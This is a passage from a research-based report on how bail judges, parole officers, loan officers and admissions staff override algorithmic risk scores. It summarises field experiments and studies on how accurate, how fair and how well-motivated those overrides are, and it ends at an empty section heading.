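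Some of it may come from low-skill judges overreacting to violent cases. Judges occasionally heard the case of someone accused of a homicide or another serious violent felony while free before trial. A different judge had usually released that person, and the case gave no information about the next defendant. Low-skill judges' release rate nevertheless fell by 5.6 percentage points over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. Most of the additional people detained were defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and misconduct among those released did not detectably fall.

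The groups also set different conditions for release. Low-skill judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to demand money bail from defendants with the same score, although the report didn't show what the defendant could afford. High-skill judges were 9 points more likely to impose drug and alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. In a survey of 28 of the judges on how they set money bail, the high-skill judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and finances, and less to race.

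These conditions make it harder to conclude that the better judges were simply better at predicting misconduct. If drug treatment or supervision helps people turn up to court, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better than other judges at choosing whom to release. Her discretion would still be valuable, and a better forecast would not replace it.

### Whether judges have other aims

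The comparison assumes that a bail judge should aim only to prevent misconduct at a given release rate. The law in this city requires this, and judges may consider a defendant's circumstances only as far as they bear on that risk. Judges might still have other aims, so some decisions that look like bad predictions could be deliberate.

Judges might care more about violence than about missed hearings, so Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis separately for missed hearings, new arrests and violent arrests. The results were similar. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

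Judges might also be lenient with young defendants, as judges in Virginia were. Such a judge would release more young defendants than the algorithm would, but should choose among them as well as the algorithm does. The researchers therefore compared judges with the algorithm separately by age, race, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

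A concern for racial equality doesn't explain the results either. For about a third of judges, the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same underlying risk was smaller than the algorithm's. If judges were giving up accuracy to narrow this gap, those with smaller gaps should have been less accurate, but they tended to be more accurate.

These tests would not detect mercy toward individuals, such as releasing a high-risk defendant because she is caring for a dying parent. Angelova and colleagues accept that a judge who pursues aims other than those set by law may fall short of the legal standard without misjudging anyone's risk. They also note that their method is hard to apply to sentencing and college admissions, which have several legitimate aims. For example, the method could not settle whether Virginia's judges were right to be lenient with young defendants.

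### Stricter supervision in Georgia

A study of parole in Georgia seems to give a much better account of overrides. Parole officers there see a risk score from 1 to 10 when they decide how closely to supervise people who have left prison. The recommendation is standard supervision for scores of 1 to 5, high supervision for 6 to 8, and specialised supervision for 9 or 10. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) examined 8,352 people released between 2013 and 2015 whose scores were next to a cut-off. Powell works for the agency that supervises them. Officers followed the recommendation for 74% of these people, chose stricter supervision for 15% and lighter supervision for 11%.

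| Officer's decision | New arrest within three years |
|---|---|
| Followed the score | 62% |
| Stricter than recommended | 55% |
| Lighter than recommended | 63% |

Assamidanov and Powell found that stricter supervision was associated with a reoffending rate 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points lower, depending on which other differences they adjusted for. Lighter supervision made no clear difference.

Reoffending rates don't show that parole officers override scores well and bail judges override them badly, because the two rates measure different groups. When a bail judge detains people who would have committed misconduct, they drop out of the figures and the rate among those released falls, whereas the people a parole officer supervises strictly stay in the figures. If officers were good at spotting people more dangerous than their scores suggested, and supervision had no effect, those people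 would have reoffended more than others with the same score. They reoffended less, so good prediction alone can't explain the result.

The study doesn't show whether close supervision prevents crime. If it does, the lenient overrides look skilful too, because people whom officers supervised lightly would have reoffended more than others unless the officers had picked safer people. If supervision has little effect, officers may have been strict with people who were unlikely to reoffend anyway, in which case they predicted badly and wasted their time.

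Assamidanov and Powell favour the first explanation. They concede that officers did not choose cases at random, but point out that officers were stricter with people who had violent convictions. If those people were already more likely to reoffend, the true benefit of supervision is larger than the measured benefit.

Other figures in the study point the opposite way. The parolees whom officers supervised more strictly than the score recommended were, on average, about a year older than those for whom officers followed the score. They had fewer previous felony arrests (5.1 against 5.6), and a smaller share had been in prison for a property crime (23% against 35%). Such people may have been less likely to be arrested again whatever the officer did. The researchers describe the assignment of parolees to officers as random, but each officer still chose which parolees to treat more strictly, so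 the two groups could still differ in risk.

Researchers could make better use of random assignment by comparing the parolees of strict and lenient officers, much as Angelova and colleagues compared judges. That would show whether extra supervision reduces reoffending. To learn whether officers choose the right people for it, the agency would also have to strictly supervise some people chosen at random, and see whether the people officers chose benefited more.

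### Race and income

In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial gaps in sentencing statewide, although their estimates could not rule out a moderate increase in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. The gap grew in the courts where the scores had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges in those courts also sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In Georgia, where the data include only Black and white parolees, Black parolees made up 65% of those whom officers supervised more strictly than the score recommended and 57% of those for whom officers followed the score. Differences in the parolees' records may explain some of this difference.

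The bail judges' reaction to a shocking case was also uneven. In the four shifts after hearing one, judges as a whole became 10 percentage points less likely to release non-white defendants, while the change for white defendants was less than 1 point and not significant.

Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan tested whether a risk score affects how judges treat poor defendants. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarises their 2020 article. The researchers asked 340 judges with sentencing experience to read a case about a man convicted of a drug offence and choose probation, jail or prison. In some versions he was a casual construction worker who had dropped out of high school, and in others he was a computer technician with a degree. Some judges also received risk information, which was the same in both versions.

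| Chance of jail or prison | Poorer defendant | Better-off defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without risk information | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With risk information | 61.2% | 44.4% |

Skeem and her colleagues suggest that a defendant's poverty affects judges in opposite ways. A judge thinking about blame may see it as a partial excuse. Risk information turns the judge's attention to the future, and poverty then looks like a reason to expect another offence. If so, the information changed how judges used a fact they already knew.

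The effect is probably smaller in real courtrooms, because the researchers chose a case where either probation or incarceration would have been reasonable, and because a judge in court has a fuller file and meets the defendant. The result also may not apply to other crimes or to low-risk defendants. Only about 85 judges saw each version of the case, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The risk information raised the chance of incarceration by about 15 points for one man and lowered it by about 15 points for the other. The average across the two men was therefore about 53% with or without the information, and reporting only that average would have made it look as if judges had ignored the information.

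The small average effect in Dane County could hide something similar. Imai and colleagues report tentative signs that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for risky men, with little effect on racial gaps. Women received a signature bond in 79% of cases without the PSA and 84% with it, compared with 74% and 72% for men. But each group had only about 200 women, so differences of this size could easily be chance.

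## Loan officers and credit models

A lender can add up what each loan earned or lost, so researchers can put a money value on a loan officer's judgement. Field studies at lenders have done this, with very different results. In car lending, a simple equation made more money than the people it replaced. In business lending, some officers improved on a model's recommendations and others made them worse, depending on what they knew and how the lender paid them.

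### How a lender uses the score

Many lenders sort applications into three bands by the model's estimate of default risk. A lender might automatically approve applications below 5%, automatically refuse those above 25%, and have an officer decide the rest after reading the file and perhaps telephoning the applicant. dotData, a software vendor, calls this middle band the "yellow queue" in car lending and reports that applications in it often end in refusal or abandonment. It also says that most underwriters (the employees who decide whether to lend and on what terms) can process 80 to 120 applications a month, typically at a cost of $40 to $70 per application.

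The bands can also make officers look worse than the model at judging risk. An officer who sees only the middle band gets the cases where the model's score is least decisive, so she will make more mistakes than the model makes on its easy cases, even if she judges risk just as well.

Lenders differ in how much they rely on scores. Khoei reports that some car lenders process a large share of their applications automatically, while others depend mainly on people. In business lending, a manager may be allowed to change the risk score itself. In the European Union, the SCHUFA ruling means that how heavily a lender relies on an outside agency's score also has legal consequences.

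Lenders almost certainly benefit from having a score. *The impact of credit scoring on consumer lending*, a study of a large car finance company, found that automated scoring appeared to raise profits by roughly $1,000 per loan. About half of the gain came from screening out high-risk borrowers and half from offering more generous loans to low-risk ones. Whether an officer should be able to overrule the score is still disputed.

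The main argument for letting her do so is that she can use *soft information*. Income, debts and missed payments are hard information, because they can be recorded on a form and checked by someone else. Soft information, such as the credibility of a borrower's explanation, is difficult to put on a form. Suppose two applicants both missed a payment in March. One was in hospital and can say when he went back to work, while the other is vague about where the money went. The model has the same missed payment for both, but an officer who telephones them can tell the two cases apart.

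Still, the officer may learn less from the call than she thinks. If the first applicant has paid on time since April, his record already shows the recovery, and a good model's score reflects it. If she then favours him because of his story, she counts the same fact twice, much as Green and Chen's volunteers did with defendants' criminal records. A charming borrower could also use the call to talk her into a bad loan.

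### An equation replaces the underwriters

The largest experiment comparing human and automated lending decisions began in 2013 at a big American car lender. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) describes how the lender randomly assigned each application either to an underwriter or to an automated system that made the decision alone. About 2 million applications from some 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

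The automated system was simple. According to the online appendix by Jansen and colleagues, it put facts about the borrower and the loan into an equation produced by a regression on default risk. The underwriters used written guidelines to place each loan in a risk tier, and charged the interest rate for that tier. A borrower who barely qualified for a tier therefore got the same rate as one who qualified easily. Some of the equation's advantage may come from pricing loans more finely, which the guidelines discouraged.

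The underwriters' loans made a 26.4% profit on the money invested, according to a 2021 presentation of *Rise of the Machines*. The machine's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more, which is the 10.2% improvement that Jansen and colleagues report. The machine's loans were also 1.6 percentage points less likely to default (6.8% in relative terms), although their interest rates were 0.44 points higher.

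About 41% of the loans were still running when the data ended, so the researchers had to estimate part of the profit using a default model trained on more than 15 years of the lender's earlier loans. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who didn't, that model would rate the defaulter as riskier 71% of the time, so these defaults were about as hard to predict as reoffending was in the Catalan experiment. The estimates don't explain the machine's advantage, which was 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans that had reached the end of their original term.

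The underwriters matched the machine on simple, low-risk loans but did worse than it on risky and complex ones. The machine's performance stayed relatively stable across both. Its profit advantage was 4.1 percentage points among the quarter of borrowers with the lowest credit scores, compared with 1.9 points among the quarter with the highest. The advantage also grew with borrowers' debt-to-income ratios, from 1.3 points in the quarter with the lowest ratios to 3.6 points in the quarter with the highest.

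Jansen and colleagues call a loan complex if defaults on similar loans had been hard to forecast. Complex loans are therefore roughly those with the most uncertain outcomes, and on these the machine outperformed the underwriters by the widest margin. But the experiment can't show whether the underwriters would have relied on the machine's recommendations, because each application went to either a person or the machine, and the underwriters saw no recommendations.

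### Paid by the contract

The underwriters may have known that some of their loans were bad. The borrower first agreed a loan through the dealership, and lenders then bid for it, with lower interest rates more likely to win. Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, reports that the underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. A low bid therefore rewarded the underwriter quickly, while the lender bore most of the cost of a later default.

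This affected their decisions on loans near one of the lender's limits. If a high-risk borrower wanted more than 125% of the car's value, such as $12,600 for a $10,000 car, the underwriter had to get an exception and charge a higher rate. At $12,500 or just under, the underwriter could still make a competitive bid. Jansen and colleagues found that underwriters were more likely than the machine to fund loans just below the limit. The borrowers they funded there also had lower credit scores and more past bankruptcies than other borrowers in the comparison.

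After three years, among loans just below the limit, the machine's had a default rate about 8 percentage points lower than the underwriters'. The machine's profit advantage was 7.5 points just below the limit, compared with 2.3 points for the other loans in the comparison. Difficulty with numbers can't easily explain this pattern, because a loan at 124.9% of the car's value is no harder to assess than one at 123%.

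Incentives may explain part of the result for complex loans. Indarte asks whether those loans were easier to manipulate, and suggests checking whether they showed more bunching below 125%. She also proposes testing whether the underwriters did better than the machine at maximising their own pay. If they did, they may have been quite good at predicting which bids would win, and had little reason to care about the rest.

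Meehl and Dawes argued that experts make poor use of their freedom to override a formula, but they had in mind experts who try to predict correctly and fail. An underwriter who funds a doubtful loan to earn the commission has a different problem, which a change in pay might fix but training or a more accurate score would not.

Car lending also suits algorithms in ways that other lending may not. As Indarte puts it, "You can sleep in your car, but you can't drive your house to work." If borrowers will try hard to keep their cars, a lender can raise interest rates without causing many more defaults. She also doubts that an algorithm would do as well in small-business lending, where soft information matters more.

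### A slider for suppliers

*Trade credit* is business lending in which a supplier delivers goods and lets the customer pay later. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with Credit2B, a company that scores customers for suppliers. Its machine-learning model, a neural network, predicts whether a customer will pay on time. The supplier's credit staff see a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line, the most the customer should owe at once.

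On 30 November 2018, Credit2B gave a random half of 428 suppliers a slider set at the recommended credit line. They could move it up or down to reflect their expertise and any private information they had about the customer. The other half saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew it was in an experiment.

Suppliers without the slider could still depart from the score to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. The researchers could not see anyone move the slider, so they measured its effect by comparing the amount each customer owed with the recommended credit line. The gap grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among those without it.

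The suppliers with the slider did not detectably increase their total lending. They made many small cuts and a smaller number of large increases, and moved some credit toward customers with lower scores. Over the next two months, the share of credit not paid on time fell by 13% more than in the other group, whereas poor judgement should have led to more late payments. They also sent fewer debts to collection agencies.

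Costello and colleagues count a late payment as a default, even if the bill is only a day overdue. A late payment is much less serious than a car buyer stopping payment altogether, and two months is a short time to judge a lender's portfolio.

Nearly all the improvement came from private firms without accounts on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. Suppliers with the slider did no better than those without it for public companies or for private firms with such accounts. Costello and colleagues suggest that the model already had good information on these firms, some of it from unconventional sources. They based their comparisons between groups on earlier theories of lending but did not register them in advance, so these findings are less secure than the overall result.

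The suppliers also used their extra discretion where the model probably had the least data and they had other sources of information. Among private firms, the slider significantly increased departures from the recommendation only for those without social media accounts. A model with little data has high epistemic uncertainty, so this is evidence against the idea that people rely on scores most where uncertainty is greatest.

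Discretion worked less well when several suppliers were competing for a customer. In those cases, suppliers with the slider gave credit that led to worse payment. They may have done so knowingly to win business, since their total orders rose by 68% more than the other group's. The increase is surprisingly large for two months in which their total lending did not detectably grow, and the order figures include customers' own projections. But if some of the increase is real, the extra orders may have been worth the late payments, and a model that predicts only late payment does not take future sales into account.

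### What the slider changed

When the experiment appeared in 2020 as *Machine plus man*, Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, asked whether the suppliers were really using private knowledge. If they were, they should have departed from the score most for customers they knew well. In fact, Sutherland points out, the extra departures were concentrated among newer customers. They also appeared larger for public companies than for private firms, although public companies publish accounts that anyone can read. (In the 2019 version, the increase was statistically significant only for private firms, but the difference between the two groups was not.)

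Suppliers told Costello and colleagues that they investigate a customer thoroughly at the start of the relationship, when the model has few past payments to learn from. So new customers may be the ones about whom a supplier has information that the model lacks.

Sutherland suggests salience as another explanation. The slider may have drawn attention to credit lines that staff had been approving out of habit, so that they looked at each customer again. This could have improved their decisions even if they had no private information to add. Which explanation is right might not matter to a company deciding whether to install a slider, but it matters to anyone who wants to know what people can contribute.

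Many suppliers required staff to attach a Credit2B report to each credit decision, and some made them get a senior manager's permission to depart from its recommendation. Moving the slider changed the recommended amount in the report itself, so staff could use their own judgement and still appear to follow the procedure. Their earlier reliance on the score may have come partly from office rules rather than a belief that it was accurate. Kentucky's bail judges were in a similar position, since they had to give a reason to override a recommendation but not to follow it.

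### A lender that brought people back

At a small-business lender in China's Zhejiang province, loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI model made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, newly hired officers have made the final decision after seeing the model's recommendation. According to *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the lender brought officers back because regulators had capped interest rates, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover the expected losses on their loans. The model then rejected so many applicants that the business no longer grew as the company wanted.

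The model uses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve a loan, how much to lend, at what interest rate and for how long. An officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who took the application. The officer can change any part of the recommendation.

Chen and colleagues analysed about 18,500 loans that officers approved in 2024. The officers were more generous than the model on every term.

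| Average terms | Model's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.15% | 14.51% |
| Length | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The model had recommended refusing 61% of these loans. This figure doesn't measure how often officers overrode the model's recommendations to refuse, because it leaves out the applications that both the model and the officer refused.

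Chen and colleagues valued the officers' changes by estimating what each loan would have earned on the model's terms and subtracting this from what it did earn. For example, suppose the model recommends lending 100,000 yuan at 18% for a year, and the officer lends 200,000 yuan at 14%. If the borrower repays everything at the end of the year, the interest is 28,000 yuan instead of 18,000, so the officer has added 10,000 yuan, or 5% of the amount lent. If the borrower pays no interest and the lender recovers only half the principal, the lender loses 100,000 yuan instead of 50,000, and the officer's contribution is −25%.

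The real results were skewed in the same way. Officers did better than the model's terms would have on 52% of loans, usually by a small amount, but a few very bad loans pulled the average contribution down to −0.5% of the amount lent.

That average is weak evidence that officers lose money. The calculation assumes that borrowers would have accepted the model's higher interest rate and repaid just as reliably. It also applies the model's terms to loans the model would have refused, although the real alternative was to lend the money to someone else or not lend it at all. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis, replacing the model's rate on those loans with the average rate on the previous month's loans. Their findings on when officers do better or worse hardly changed, and these are more useful than the overall average.

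### What the officers knew and whom they knew

Researchers can rarely observe soft information. In a discussion of *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Liu lists some substitutes they have used, such as the distance between the borrower and the lender. At the Chinese company, however, officers wrote comments when they approved a loan. One comment was that the applicant had a lawsuit pending but was the plaintiff, and another was that the applicant's son was willing to share the interest payments.

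Chen and colleagues compared how much the officers contributed to profit on loans with and without such comments, and under various pressures. The differences below are in percentage points of the amount lent.

| Circumstance | Share of loans | Difference in officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Comment mentions family support | 7.7% | +0.9 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit | 8.3% | +0.6 |
| Long comment | 26.9% | +0.5 |
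| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +0.2 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same place | 5.0% | −1.1 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than colleagues | 55.1% | −0.7 |
| Last working hour on Friday | 2.9% | −0.6 |
| Borrower has loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −1.4 |
| Officer has little experience of the borrower's industry | 21.6% | −0.7 |
| Half-hour before dinner | 8.0% | −0.4 |

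The comments seem to contain information. They were most valuable where the officer had overruled a refusal, which is where one would hope to find a good reason. But the model could use some of this information too. If a son's offer to help pay predicts repayment, the lender could add a question about family support to its application form and include the answer in the model.

Officers did slightly better with borrowers referred by someone they or the company knew, and worse with borrowers from their own home town. Officers may learn something about a borrower's character from a referral, while a shared home town may just make the borrower harder to refuse. They may not know which of these is influencing them.

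The company also pressured officers to approve loans. It displayed their progress on a large screen in the meeting room, and those with more approvals were likely to receive a larger bonus. On 1 July 2024 it began giving equal weight in its evaluations to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on loans approved in the previous 12 months. After this change, several kinds of soft information were associated with larger gains. The penalties for a shared home town and for late Friday decisions were no longer statistically significant, but officers who had fallen behind their colleagues still did worse.

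Better incentives had a drawback, because they gave officers more to think about. The penalties for complicated cases grew, and signs of fatigue appeared only in the second half of the year. All the officers moved to the new policy at once, so other changes during the year, including their growing experience with the model, might explain some of these differences.

Officers did worse when they were tired, in their busiest hours and before dinner. If they had saved effort by accepting all the model's terms, their contribution would have been zero, which is better than the average of −0.5%. They apparently kept changing the recommendations instead, and changed them badly.

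### Whether the studies conflict

Jansen and colleagues made a different comparison from Costello and colleagues, so their findings may not conflict, even though the first study seems to support removing people from lending decisions and the second giving them more freedom.

| Study | Deciders and dates | Score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | Car-loan underwriters, from 2013 | Regression equation | Machine alone against people |
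| Costello and colleagues | Suppliers' credit staff, 2018–2019 | Neural network | Score with more discretion against score with less |
| Chen and colleagues | Small-business loan officers, 2024 | Machine-learning model | Officer's terms against the model's terms on the same loan |

Suppose a lender earns $90 per application with people alone, $100 with a model alone and $103 when people can adjust the model's recommendation. An experiment like the one in car lending would show that using the model alone earns $10 more than using people alone, and one like the slider experiment would show that letting people adjust the recommendation adds another $3. Both results would be correct, but a manager who read only the first might remove people altogether and lose the extra $3 per application.

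The results for difficult borrowers are harder to reconcile. Underwriters did worst on complex car loans, but suppliers' discretion helped most with obscure private firms. These may be different kinds of difficulty. An underwriter has plenty of recorded facts about a car buyer with two bankruptcies, heavy debts and an unsteady income, but has to combine them. A new family firm has few recorded facts, and the supplier may know some that are missing. Chen and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Liu in which officers at a small-business lender used fewer pieces of hard information than a model did and gave too much weight to the most noticeable ones. The officers in Chen and colleagues' own study also did badly with borrowers who had several loans, even when they could see the model's recommendation.

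The evidence doesn't fully support this explanation. Jansen and colleagues give thin credit files, which show little borrowing history, as an example of what might make a loan complex. The people in the two experiments also had different incentives, and the suppliers dealt with the same customers month after month.

### When an override pays

A hypothetical example shows how the same officer can make money on thin files and lose it on standard ones. Suppose a repaid loan earns $1,000 and a default costs $4,000. The lender breaks even when one borrower in five defaults, so it sets the model to refuse any applicant whose predicted risk of default is above 20%.

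The model gives 100 applicants with short credit histories a 25% risk of default. It has little data on them, so it uses the average for such people. It gives the same score to another 100 applicants with long credit histories, based on much better evidence. It would refuse all 200. An officer interviews them and approves 60 from each group.

| | Thin files | Standard files |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved against the model's advice | 60 | 60 |
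| Borrowers who default | 6 | 15 |
| Profit on repaid loans | $54,000 | $45,000 |
| Loss on defaults | $24,000 | $60,000 |
| Total effect of the overrides | +$30,000 | −$15,000 |

With thin files, the loan officer learns from interviews which applicants have steady customers or family support, and only 10% of the people she approves default. With standard files, she hears explanations for missed payments that the model has already taken into account, so she chooses no better than chance and 25% default.

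If she chose among the standard files well enough to cut the defaults from 15 to 13, she would be doing better than chance, but the overrides would still lose $5,000. She would have to cut the defaults to 12 to break even.

A study of this officer's overrides could find that they make money or lose it, depending on the mix of applicants. Her overrides make $15,000 when there are equal numbers of thin and standard files, but lose $15,000 when there are three standard files for every thin one. If the lender let her override the model only on thin files, it would keep the $30,000 gain from each hundred thin files. It could apply that rule in advance because it knows how much credit history each applicant has, even though it doesn't know which scores are wrong.

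But the loan officer may not use her discretion where it is worth most to the lender. At $41 per contract, she would earn $2,460 from the thin files and the same amount from the standard ones. If the standard files are quicker to approve, the commission will give her an incentive to favor the loans that lose money.

### Applicants who were refused

All these comparisons face the problem of selective outcomes. Jansen and colleagues know only how the lender's funded loans turned out, so they cannot tell whether the underwriters or the machine rejected people who would have repaid. Random assignment should have given both similar applicants, but it does not solve this problem. Indarte would have liked to see the characteristics of rejected applicants, partly to check that the assignment was random.

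Costello and colleagues could not see refusals directly either. In one check, they assumed that a supplier had refused credit if an existing customer disappeared from its records after the slider was introduced. This assumption made their results slightly stronger, but a customer may disappear simply because it ordered nothing that month.

Chen and colleagues studied only approved loans. Officers overruled the model so often that the data include repayments by thousands of borrowers whom the model would have refused. A fully automated lender would have no such data. The study's data omit applications that the model recommended approving but the officer refused.

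Those refusals could change how we judge the officers. In the invented example, suppose an officer also refuses 20 applicants whom the model would approve. If 3 of them would have defaulted, the lender gives up $17,000 in profit to avoid $12,000 in losses, so her caution costs it $5,000. If 6 would have defaulted, her caution saves it $10,000. The lender can't tell from its books which is true. To find out, it would have to lend to a random sample of the people its officers want to refuse, and accept the losses on those who don't repay.

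## University admission with a predicted score

Admissions officers forecast how well each applicant would do as a student, and they also choose a class. The forecast can be right or wrong, but the choice depends on what the university wants. It may want high grades but also enough engineers, some musicians, and some students whose parents never went to college. Two officers can therefore agree on every forecast and still admit different people, and later grades can't show which of them was right.

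Researchers studying university admission can usually check only whether a score changes who gets in, while those studying forecasting can check whether people would predict better if they relied on a score more.

### Predicting success in graduate school

In the spring of 1969, staff in the University of Oregon's psychology department rated their graduate students from 1, for those who had dropped out in academic difficulty, to 5, for outstanding ones. In his 1979 article on simple formulas, Dawes used the ratings of 111 students to compare the forecasts of the admissions committee, which had rated each applicant, with those of a formula that combined scores on a standard entrance test, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college.

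| Forecast | Correlation with later ratings | Chance of picking the better of two students |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions committee | 0.19 | 56% |
| Formula with weights fitted to past students | 0.38 | 62% |
| Formula with equal weights | 0.48 | 66% |

(The last column assumes that forecasts and ratings follow a bell curve. A coin toss would score 50%.)

The comparison is weaker than it looks. The committee's rating scale changed slightly from year to year, so Dawes could use its ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. With so few students, the committee's true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.6. The sample also included only admitted students, whom the committee had presumably rated fairly highly, so its ratings could only separate good applicants from slightly better ones. This probably limited the formula less, because the committee had not used it to choose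 the students.

In a larger study at the University of Illinois, 80 graduate students each predicted the first-year grades of 90 others from ten facts about them. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. A formula that weighted the facts equally had a correlation of 0.60, and none of the 80 students beat it. Formulas that imitated each student's way of judging also did better than the students, with an average correlation of 0.50. These formulas applied the same weights every time, unlike the students. Dawes found that randomly chosen weights did just as well as the imitations, as long as each fact counted in the right direction, so the students' sense of which facts mattered most added little.

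The formulas still left most of the variation in success unexplained. A dean who saw the Oregon correlations, roughly 0.4 for the formula and 0.2 for the committee, wrote that "twice nothing is nothing". Dawes replied that explaining 16% of the variation is better than explaining 4%, and that nobody had shown the other 84% to be predictable. Some of it may depend on chance, such as whether a student's research group falls apart. He suspected that people dislike formulas because a formula comes with a figure for how badly it predicts, while judgement lets them keep believing that the future is predictable. He based this on conversations with colleagues and did not test it. If he was right, people should rely on scores less when the outcome is more uncertain, as Dietvorst and Bharti later found.

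He was also wary of exceptions. If an officer admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, an applicant with a higher score loses the place, and that applicant might have had an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

### Formulas against holistic judgement

*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies in which a formula and a person predicted the same outcome. The person had roughly the same information as the formula, or more. The formulas' predictions of students' grades had an average correlation of 0.58 with the actual grades, compared with 0.48 for the people's predictions. On the same assumption as before, the formulas would pick the better of two students about 70% of the time and the people about 66%.

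For other academic outcomes, such as staff ratings and completing the degree, the averages were almost equal, at 0.47 for formulas and 0.46 for people. This result depends heavily on one 1964 study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings reached 0.74 and the formula 0.54. Without that study, the average for people falls to about 0.38.

The evidence is also thin and old. It consists of nine student samples from studies published between 1943 and 1972, including the one from Oregon. Many of the judges were counsellors, academic staff or psychology students who had never worked in an admissions office. Kuncel and colleagues studied five outcomes, three of which concerned jobs. When they applied their strictest correction for formulas fitting chance patterns in the data, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five.

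Like the car-lending experiment, these studies are limited because the people in them never saw the formula's forecast. They suggest that an officer could gain from a score, but they don't show whether she would use it.

### Betting on a model after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), which gave the phenomenon its name, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 361 people, mostly in their early twenties, to play an admissions officer for an MBA programme. Participants saw eight facts about a real past student, such as test scores, work experience and essay quality, and predicted the student's percentile when classmates were ranked for success. The measure of success combined grades, classmates' respect, the prestige of the student's first employer, and promotions and raises two years later.

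Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts for ten students or on a statistical model's. Before choosing, one group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

In the ten bonus rounds, the model's predictions were off by 22 percentile points on average, only slightly better than the participants' 27. If the students were spread evenly across the percentiles, participants would have done slightly better by ignoring the applications and answering "50th" every time, which would have given an average error of about 25 points.

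People who had seen the model's forecasts, even those who had watched it beat their own, chose it less often than people who had not. They also had less confidence in the model, averaging about 2.5 on a five-point scale compared with about 3.1 for the others. Seeing their own errors, which were larger than the model's, made no significant difference to their confidence in themselves. In a later experiment, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Again, those who had seen the model's errors chose it less often, and wanting to back their own judgement can't explain that result because their own forecasts were not an option.

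Another experiment addresses whether people rely more on a score when the task is harder. All 206 participants practised alongside the model, but the researchers paid them for accuracy under different rules. People who earned money for getting within 20 percentiles were less likely to choose the model than people who had to get within 5, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were also significantly less likely to choose it than people whose pay depended on their average error. People with the 20-percentile target were more confident in their own forecasts than the other groups, and about as confident in the model. The students were equally hard to predict in every group, so people's choices depended on how likely they thought they were to succeed.

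As in lending, real admissions officers can follow the score for some applicants and override it for others. They also get feedback so slowly that this kind of aversion might take most of a career to develop.

### Two scores for the same applicant

Lee and colleagues studied real admissions officers choosing an incoming class, and examined whether an applicant's chance of admission depended on which of two scores the officer happened to see.

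The experiment took place in the regular admissions round of 2022 at a highly selective American university. The admissions office's previous screening tool depended on standardised test scores, which many applicants had stopped submitting during the pandemic. The office replaced it with a machine-learning model that predicted each applicant's probability of admission. Officers saw the prediction as a number from 1 to 10 beside the application, with 10 for the tenth of applicants most likely to get in. They could use it to decide which files to read first or to notice someone they might have overlooked, but it did not automatically admit or reject anyone.

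The model was trained on the office's past decisions, much as the Illinois formulas imitated the judges, so its score did not forecast grades or graduation. An office that followed such a score closely would tend to repeat its earlier choices, including any unfair ones. The model used school records, essays, activities and personal background, but not letters of recommendation.

The researchers trained one version, Model 1, on the regular round of 2020–21 and another, Model 2, on that year and the year before. Given one successful and one unsuccessful past applicant, Model 1 rated the successful one higher 87% of the time and Model 2 88%. Yet they gave different scores to 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in the experiment. The computer chose at random which model's score to display for each applicant, and the officers did not know which model it was.

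Every score shown to officers was one that the university could reasonably have used anyway. Model 2 did slightly better in testing, but its older data might have been out of date, so nobody could say in advance which model was preferable. Doctors use similar reasoning when they randomly assign patients to two treatments without knowing which works better. Deliberately raising some applicants' scores and lowering others' would also have tested officers' reliance, but it would have been unethical, because the researchers would have knowingly misled officers about people whose education was at stake. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design still had real consequences for applicants who by chance got the less favourable score.

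### What the officers did with the scores

The experiment can only measure an effect where the models disagreed, which happened for 14,305 applicants.

| | Applicants | Admitted when officers saw the higher score | Admitted when officers saw the lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 gave the higher score | 7,166 | 4.5% | 4.2% |
| Model 2 gave the higher score | 7,139 | 4.3% | 3.7% |
| Both combined | 14,305 | 4.4% | 4.0% |

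Seeing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also found no significant effect in any of the groups they examined, including women, international applicants and the first in their family to attend college.

Applicants with higher displayed scores were much more likely to be admitted, which Lee and colleagues treat as evidence that the scores influence decisions. But the models had learned to predict this office's decisions, so the pattern would appear even if no officer had looked at a score.

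### How much the result rules out

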